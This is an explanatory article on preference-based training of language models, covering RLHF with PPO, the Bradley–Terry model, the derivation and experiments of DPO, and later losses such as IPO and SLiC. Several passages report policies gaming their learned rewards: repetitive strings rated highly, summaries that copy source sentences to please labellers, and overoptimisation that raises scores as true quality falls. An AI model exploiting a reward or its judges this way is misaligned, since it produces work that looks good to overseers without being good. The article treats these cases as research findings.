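# Learning rewards end-to-end from human preferences

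## Preferences, rewards and the two-stage method

Learning from human preferences is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what a good result is. People compare two of the system's answers to the same request, or two short clips of its behaviour, and pick the better one. Thousands of these choices then guide the training. The usual method has two stages. It first fits a separate model that predicts people's choices by scoring each answer, and then trains the system to earn high scores. End-to-end methods merge the two stages into one. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023.

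Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical *reward*. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A robot's action might be a push on one joint. For a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), it is usually simplest to treat a whole answer as one action, so the policy gives a probability to every answer the model might give to a prompt.

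Someone has to supply the reward, which is hard for most things people care about. A reward for a simulated walking robot is manageable to write by hand. The one described in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds points for survival and forward movement and subtracts some for effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) argues that many goals have no usable formula, giving the example of scrambling an egg well, which would have to be defined in terms of a robot's sensor readings. For language, the available formulas are crude. ROUGE, a standard measure of summaries, counts the overlap in wording with a summary that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries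 from ordinary models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the paper's best models.

### Why people compare and do not score

The obvious alternative to a formula is to ask people for marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried this early in the project described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), but gave it up. A mark can at best carry more information than a choice, but two good labellers (the people hired to judge) would often use the scale differently. Marks could also bunch on a few values, such as 7 and 8, which would let a careless labeller pass the quality checks with a simple trick. Marks also drifted as the model changed, because labellers got used to its new level and shifted their standards.

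Comparisons avoid most of this, because people judge each answer against the other. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of label with a simulated judge that makes no mistakes. Comparisons worked much better on robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much, while neither kind was consistently better on Atari video games. Another advantage, which Lambert puts first in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

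The basic unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one that a labeller marked as better (the *chosen* answer) and one as worse (the *rejected* answer). These labels are noisy even when labellers try to be accurate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model of human choices should therefore predict probabilities.

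### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all the methods in this field use the same one, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

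The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

The model's predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so rewards have no natural zero, and adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The model also makes the fairly strong assumption that reward gaps add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real people may not follow this pattern, and no assignment of rewards fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert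 argues that actual preferences shift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions (accuracy, tone, length, taste) that the model reduces to one number. This reduction lets standard optimisation methods handle the problem.

### The two stages in order

The common name for the two-stage method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the version that became the template to turn GPT-3, a language model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

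The method begins with a preliminary step, *supervised fine-tuning*. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already follows instructions tolerably well. The later stages start from this model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the *reference policy*, which the trained policy should stay fairly close to.

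Then comes the collection of pairs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking is an efficient way to get comparisons, since an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairs. (Those 36 are far from independent, though. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, and they had to keep each prompt's pairs together.)

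With the pairs in hand, the first stage proper fits an *explicit reward model*. This is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

averaged over all the pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again: minimising the loss means choosing the rewards under which the labellers' actual choices were most probable. Suppose the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead. The loss is 0.13. If it rates the two answers equally the loss is 0.69, and if it puts the *rejected* answer 2 points ahead, 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round. How good does the result get? In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of labellers who had supplied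 their training data and 70% of the choices of labellers who had not. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves, so there was probably not much more to extract.

The second stage trains the policy, π, against the fitted reward model, which now stays fixed. The aim is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts from the dataset and answers drawn from the policy itself, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference policy. In practice, each answer's score is its reward minus β times that logarithm. With β at 0.1, a value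 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, an answer that has become ten times as probable as under the reference policy loses 0.23 points, and one that has become a million times as probable loses 1.4.

The penalty matters because the reward model has seen only a narrow range of answers, and its scores outside that range mean little. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories in a positive tone without the penalty, it produced strings like "easily easily easily", which the scoring model rated highly. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. In the same project, a bug reversed the reward but left the penalty's pull towards natural language in place, so overnight the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been instructed to rate lowest.

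Even with a penalty, the policy can optimise the learned reward too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and had people judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first, then fell while the reward model's predictions kept rising, until its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This loss of true quality as training continues to raise a learned reward is called *overoptimisation*.

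The second stage needs reinforcement learning because an answer is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the trainer cannot use ordinary calculus to work out how a small change in the policy would alter a sampled answer's reward. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO draws a batch of answers from the current policy, then makes those that received more reward than expected more likely and the others less likely. A second learned network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO reuses each batch for several updates, but removes the incentive to push any probability beyond a set ratio of its old value (typically 20% either way), so that no single round changes the policy too much.

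### Win rates and best-of-N

The finished policy is usually measured by its *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to that of a fixed baseline. InstructGPT had a win rate of 85% against the original GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% against GPT-3 with helpful examples in its prompt. Labellers even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

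However, a win rate is only as reliable as its judges. The summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' policy beat human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, but the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers seem to have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Taking the first three sentences of the source beat the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% of the time on news articles. Length can also inflate a win rate. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the win rate by about 5 percentage points, though the larger model still won about 65% of the time.

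A reward model can also improve answers without a second stage. In *best-of-N sampling*, the fine-tuned model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The policy doesn't change, but each answer takes N times the work. Researchers often use this method to test a scoring rule separately from the reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare ROUGE with their own reward models. As N grew, picking by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a much lower quality, than picking by a reward model.

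### From simulated robots to chatbots

Researchers had been using rankings and comparisons to train agents since at least 2011, mostly on small problems with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their judges compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and about 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula.

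Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. The model needed only 5,000 comparisons to learn a story style, while summarising took 60,000 and still led to the copying described above. Stiennon and colleagues blamed the mismatch between labellers and researchers, and trained their labellers much more closely. Their model's summaries avoided the copying, and people preferred them to human-written ones. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and ChatGPT made the technique famous at the end of that year. Today it is one part of a longer process, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, and they use preferences mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to check.

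### Why one step looked attractive

The two-stage method worked, but it took a lot of computing. PPO training uses the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function, and in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size. The policy must also generate new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million of these answers per training run, compared with at most 60,000 human labels. Reinforcement learning for Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter model, small by later standards, took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

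It could also be unstable. In tests on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues found that their algorithm without its limit on updates did worse on average than a policy acting at random. The limit helps a great deal, but Ziegler and colleagues still saw runs with the same β and different random seeds end up at quite different distances from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave this complexity and instability as their reason for seeking something simpler. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when their paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most of the open models that people called "aligned" had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

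Ziegler and colleagues had already tried several times to share parameters between the reward model and the policy, hoping to save computation and to keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. These attempts failed because the policy trained on far more examples than the reward model, and the researchers could not keep both good at once.

Later work avoids the two-stage method in two ways. One is to drop the separate reward model and compute the reward from the policy's own probabilities, as DPO does. The other is to keep a reward model but train it jointly with the policy, which has been tested mainly on robotics and other control tasks.

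## How a language model can serve as its own reward model

DPO keeps the objective from the second stage of RLHF, which is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. PPO searches for the best policy by trial and error, but the objective also has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula can also be inverted to give a reward for which a given policy is best. A trainer can therefore use the policy in place of the reward model and fit it to people's choices. No further training is needed, because the fitted policy is already the best one for the reward it defines.

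### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose for the moment that someone has supplied the reward r(x, y), and take a single prompt x. Written out in full, the aim is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the average runs over answers y drawn from the policy π. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), both terms then fit inside one logarithm:

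minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence, which is also an average log-ratio between two distributions. The trouble is that the expression underneath π is not a distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its own total fixes that. The total is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every possible answer y

and its usual name is the *partition function*. With π* standing for the rescaled distribution, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reward, the reference policy and β. That leaves the KL term, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π* itself:

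π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

A toy case with three possible answers makes this concrete. Let β be 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward r | Reference × exp(r) | Best policy | log(best / reference) |
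|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.78, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth. B has the highest reward, but the best policy doesn't always answer B because there is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Always answering B gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.20, for a net of 0.80. The reference policy has an average reward of 1.10 and no penalty. The policy in the table has an average reward of 1.53 and a penalty of 0.21, for a net of 1.33, which is the highest any policy can reach.

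β determines how far the rewards can move the probabilities. With β at 0.5, the best policy answers B 81% of the time. With β at 5, the probabilities barely change, to 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16, and the best policy still answers A more often than B.

The formula predates its use on chatbots. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, credit it to papers from 2007 and 2019. The formula alone is not much help with a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. For answers of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about 10²³⁵ terms.

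### Reading the reward off the policy

The way round the sum is to solve the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute. A language model gives a probability to each token in turn, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so one pass through each model is enough. The second term still contains the impossible sum. But it is the *same* number for every answer to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. When one reward is subtracted from the other, β log Z(x) cancels:

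P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

Each number in the last column of the table is lower than the original reward by log Z, or 1.33. Log Z cancels when we subtract one number from another, so B is still 1.00 above A and 2.00 above C, as in the original rewards. We can therefore use the formula to predict that people prefer B to A 73% of the time without knowing Z.

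In practice nobody has π*. What people do have is a pile of choices, and a policy π with adjustable parameters. DPO puts π where π* stood and adjusts it until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For one preference pair,

loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

averaged over all the pairs. The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the *implicit reward* of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable. The whole expression inside σ, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, is the *margin*.

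This is the same loss that the two-stage method uses to fit its explicit reward model, except that the score is a ratio of probabilities instead of the output of a separate network. DPO therefore fits a reward model that has the form of a policy, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Lambert thinks people often miss this and take DPO to be a way of training a policy *instead of* a reward model.

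The second stage, reinforcement learning, is unnecessary because each update changes the reward and its best policy together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states as a lemma that every policy is already the best one for its own implicit reward. Substituting the implicit reward of any policy π into the formula for the best policy turns the factor exp(r/β) into π/π_ref. The reference probabilities then cancel and Z equals 1, leaving π.

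DPO still assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the usual reward model does, so it shares that model's errors about how people choose. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for labellers who rank several answers at once, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The partition function cancels in this version too.

### Why the missing constant does no harm

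Rafailov and colleagues show that a reward that is off by log Z is still usable, by sorting rewards into classes. Two rewards are *equivalent* if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). In the toy case, the rewards 1, 2, 0 are equivalent to 101, 102, 100.

Such a shift changes neither the Bradley–Terry model's predictions nor the best policy. Adding 100 to each reward multiplies every entry in the table's fourth column by the same factor. It also multiplies Z by that factor, so the factor cancels when we divide by Z. We therefore can't distinguish equivalent rewards using preference data, but we don't need to in order to find the best policy.

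The paper's main theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives β log(π*/π_ref), by the rearranged formula above. The result is in the same class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Each class contains only one such reward. If two of them differed by f(x), their policies would differ by the constant factor exp(f(x)/β), and since the probabilities in each policy must sum to 1, that factor has to be 1. For the class that contains 1, 2, 0, this reward is −0.33, 0.67, −1.33.

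So restricting the reward to this form loses no generality, as long as the policy can be any distribution. A real network can't represent every distribution, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) works out what DPO converges to when the network can't represent the true reward. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a token-by-token version of the theorem, in which the free term may depend on the tokens written so far as well as the prompt.

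Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy much harder to find. Suppose every answer scores around 100. An algorithm that makes sampled answers more probable in proportion to their reward will then push up both good and bad answers, and noise will hide the small differences that matter. PPO therefore needs to subtract an estimate of the expected reward. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO is unstable partly because this estimate is hard to learn. DPO needs no such baseline because it works with differences between rewards.

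In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the two methods share an objective. They start from the correct observation that the best policy's log-ratio between two answers equals the reference policy's log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, the best policy favours it too, as in the example above, where A stayed more probable than B with β at 5. They argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes this never happens, and that the equivalence fails when it does. But the algebra holds for any reward without that assumption, and they acknowledge that a perfect run of RLHF would end at the same policy. The behaviour they describe seems to be a property of the KL penalty, which both methods have. In practice, because DPO's loss measures improvement over the reference policy, the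 loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one.

### What one training step does

To lower the loss, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the policy's parameters raises it fastest, and then steps the opposite way. The reference policy is frozen, so its terms drop out, and for a single pair

gradient = −β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ log π(chosen|x) − ∇ log π(rejected|x) ]

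The term in square brackets is the direction that raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales each pair's contribution to the update. At the start the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so every implicit reward and every margin is 0, and every pair gets a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order, with a margin of −2, gets a weight of 0.88. As with an explicit reward model, the pairs in the wrong order get the largest weights, and the weights on the others never quite reach zero.

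With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The factor is this large because per-token changes multiply across a whole answer. If both answers have 50 tokens, each token of the chosen answer only has to become about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less.

The weight matters a lot. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. Because a log-probability has no lower bound, this method can keep lowering a rejected answer's indefinitely. It worked adequately on the simplest of their tasks, but when summarizing Reddit posts, the trained model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over.

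The whole training loop fits in a few lines. Here `logp` is the sum of the log-probabilities that a model gives to an answer's tokens:

```
policy = copy(reference)
for prompt, chosen, rejected in preference_pairs:
    r_chosen   = beta * (logp(policy, prompt, chosen)   - logp(reference, prompt, chosen))
    r_rejected = beta * (logp(policy, prompt, rejected) - logp(reference, prompt, rejected))
    loss = -log(sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected))
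    adjust the policy's parameters to reduce the loss
```

Actual DPO training differs from an update on a single pair mainly in handling many pairs at a time. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64, a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps, and a β of 0.1 (0.5 for summaries). The policy generates no text during training, which needs only two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy's probabilities never change, so they can be computed once before training starts, and the model doesn't have to stay in memory. Lambert notes that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

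Ideally, the reference policy is the fine-tuned model that wrote the answers in the data, but for public datasets that model has often not been released. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference policy, so that it at least resembles the model that wrote the answers.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the first, a controlled test of optimisation, a version of GPT-2 received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, so the experimenters knew the true reward, which is never the case with human preferences. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to order all six possible pairs, which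 produced 150,000 pairs with no labelling errors.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports 22 training runs of DPO, PPO and simpler methods at various settings, with the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy measured every 100 steps. Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward each method gets at a given divergence, and the upper edge of a method's points is its *frontier*. DPO's frontier was above PPO's at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward itself, although DPO had seen only comparisons.

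If a perfect optimiser had the true reward, it would find the best policy, and no method could get more reward at the same distance. DPO got more reward than PPO even when PPO had the true reward, so PPO must have stopped well short of the optimum. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimises the shared objective efficiently on a small, clean problem, but it can't show how well either method works with real labels.

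The second task used real human preferences. The policy, a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J, summarised Reddit posts, and the preference pairs came from labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected three years earlier. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged each summary against one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always writes the most probable next token. As higher temperatures made sampling more random, PPO's win rate fell as far as that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO also beat the best result from best-of-N sampling. Imitating the chosen summaries hardly improved on the starting model, so the gain came from the contrast between chosen and rejected summaries. The team had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better still.

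To test whether GPT-4 is a fair judge, the team recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, and showed them pairs of summaries without saying which method had produced each one. The volunteers preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. These covered only about 150 pairs, most of them judged twice, so the standard error is three or four percentage points, and DPO's lead is real but modest. The volunteers agreed with one another on 65% of the doubly judged pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 67%, so it was about as good a judge as another volunteer.

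However, GPT-4's choices depended on the wording of the prompt. When the experimenters asked which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's only 47% of the time, which would make PPO the winner. When they also asked it to penalise irrelevant detail, the figure rose to 54%. They used the second wording for the main results because it matched human judgments more closely. That is a reasonable choice, but a four-point gap, such as 61% against 57%, is hard to rely on when a change of wording can move the result by seven points.

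"Direct Preference Optimization" also tests both summarisers on news articles, which neither had been trained on. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at a slightly higher temperature, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO's. DPO kept its lead, which was mildly surprising because PPO had been trained on extra Reddit posts that DPO was not trained on.

The third task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from a public dataset made by Anthropic. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and its answers were compared with those the original labellers had chosen. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the chosen answers, and it roughly matched picking the best of 128 samples with a reward model. The experiment had no proper comparison with PPO. The team tried a PPO-trained model that others had published,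 but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the untuned Pythia, and used best-of-128 as a stand-in for what PPO should achieve. Examples in the paper's appendix also show how unreliable the judging could be. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model got to nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", while GPT-4 judged the dataset's chosen answer of 11 to be correct.

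### How strong was the opponent?

The PPO runs were the weak point of these comparisons. In 2024 other teams repeated the summarisation task with the same preference data and GPT-4 as judge, and mostly found the opposite, with PPO ahead of DPO. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) reports a win rate of 62% for PPO and 53% for DPO, both with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. *REBEL* (2024) reports 67% and 54% at the same size. So a model less than half the size of GPT-J did better with well-tuned PPO than GPT-J had done in 2023, although the base models differ and the judge's instructions may have too. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), however, DPO's summaries beat PPO's 59% of the time, almost the same figure as in the original human study.

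One likely reason PPO's results vary so much between teams is that they depend on many implementation details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, built an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation system and listed more than 20 details they had to settle. One is whether to turn off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. If it is left on, the same answer gets a different probability each time, which distorts both the KL penalty and the ratio that PPO uses to limit its updates. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that PPO also needs large batches and a slowly updated reference policy. An off-the-shelf PPO implementation in early 2023 probably had several of these details wrong.

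The 2023 experiments are therefore better evidence that DPO works with little tuning than that it beats PPO. For most people who wanted to train a model at the time, DPO's working with little tuning was the useful finding. Even so, by Lambert's account, it took until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well on general chatbots, including a surprisingly low learning rate. Zephyr-β came out that October and set off a wave of open models. Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B later used DPO or a close variant at far larger sizes than the original paper had tried. SLiC-HF, a direct method with a different loss, had appeared slightly before DPO but did not catch on. Many other direct methods followed, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into a taxonomy with four main branches.

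## Alternatives to the DPO loss

Most of these later methods keep DPO's training loop and change only the loss. Some still use the margin but penalise it differently. Others replace the margin with another quantity, which can remove the need for a reference policy, or even for preference pairs.

### One margin, many losses

DPO's loss, −log σ(z), is the function log(1 + e^(−z)) applied to the margin z. The training loop would work just as well with another function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, therefore write the loss for a pair as

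loss = f(z)

Predicting which of two answers a labeller picked is a binary classification problem, and statisticians have been designing losses for such problems for decades. Almost any of these losses can serve as f, provided it slopes downwards at z = 0, so that the first updates widen the margin. Three of the losses correspond to well-known direct methods. The last four columns of the table give −f′(z), which measures how strongly each loss increases the margin.

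| Method | f(z) | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| IPO (squared) | (z − ½)² | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

DPO never quite stops pushing. SLiC pushes at full strength until the margin reaches 1, then stops. IPO aims for a margin of exactly ½ and pulls back any pair that overshoots. (The squared form here is the one in Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*. Tang and colleagues write (z − 1)², which gives the same method with β doubled.)

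DPO's main argument applies to the whole family. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is also the best policy for the reward that a separate reward model would learn by minimising the same f. Each loss therefore still defines an implicit reward, but the meaning of that reward depends on f. Under the logistic loss, the gap between two rewards is the log-odds that people choose one answer over the other. Under the squared loss, the reward measures how often an answer would beat a random answer from the data. The hinge loss treats all gaps above 1 alike, so their size carries little information. However, *Cal-DPO* (2024) points out that the squared and hinge losses do not require the Bradley–Terry model to hold.

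The hinge in the table is a tidied version of SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback). Liu and colleagues give the original loss as

loss = max(0, δ − log π(chosen|x) + log π(rejected|x)) − λ log π(y*|x)

where δ is a fixed margin and y* is a good answer, either from the fine-tuning data or the best of several candidates. It has no reference policy, so it has no implicit reward in the strict sense. The second term keeps the model close to ordinary good answers by making it go on imitating them. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), other researchers soon divided the probabilities by those of a reference policy, which turned SLiC into a hinge version of DPO.

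### Labels that never vary

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) was motivated by a concern that DPO can keep widening the reward gap between two answers without limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) considers two answers, A and B, where labellers always prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model can predict a 100% preference only if the reward gap is infinite. The best policy weights each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), and an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so B's probability goes to zero whether β is 0.01 or 100. If A's reference probability is 50%, the KL penalty for always answering A is only 0.69β, which cannot offset an infinite reward gap.

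People rarely agree that completely, but small datasets can make it look as if they do. Every pair looks unanimous when it has only one label. Even with three labellers, if 80% of people prefer A, all three will choose A about half the time.

The two-stage method has the same problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues think it avoids the problem in practice because reward models underfit. Regularisation keeps the reward models' scores finite, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

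Their remedy starts from a more general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(P) minus τ times the KL divergence. Here P is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to a random one from the data, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ has the same role as β. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds grow without limit as P approaches 100%, and raising P from 99% to 99.9% increases them as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

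IPO uses P itself, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. The resulting loss is

loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )², where h = log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) )

The quantity h is the margin before multiplication by β. The target can be worked out from the earlier example of A and B if each makes up half the data. A random opponent for A is A itself half the time, which counts as half a win, and B the other half, so A's win rate is 75% and B's is 25%. The difference is ½, and dividing it by τ gives the target, 1/(2τ).

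With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so training stops when the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy gave each answer 50%, A ends up at 99.3%. With τ = 1, it ends up at 62%, and with τ = 10, at 51%. DPO would take A to 100% in all three cases.

The two losses also differ when the labels vary. Suppose A wins 80% of many labels for this pair. IPO with τ = 0.1 settles at h = 3, whereas DPO with β = 0.1 reaches 13.9. The same coefficient therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference model in IPO than in DPO.

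Azar and colleagues tested this only on toy problems, with no language model. In one, a policy chose among three answers, and the data compared each pair once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put all its probability on A at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. When an answer never won a comparison, DPO also drove its probability to zero. That case is probably more common in real data, where most answers appear once or twice and many never win.

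Tang and colleagues expect this to cause less trouble in actual language models than the toy problems suggest, because real preferences are almost never unanimous. They trained summarisers with six choices of f and many values of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the measure of true quality. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, quality rose and then fell, and the curves for all six losses looked much the same. The best β differed, however, at around 1 for the squared losses and nearer 10 for most of the others. If DPO moves a policy too far from the reference policy, raising β is therefore often enough to fix it, although that would not help with truly unanimous labels trained to convergence.

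All of these choices of f leave two other weaknesses. The loss restrains the policy only on answers in the data, while the KL divergence depends on the answers the policy generates. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so training can make the chosen answer less probable, as discussed in a separate section below.

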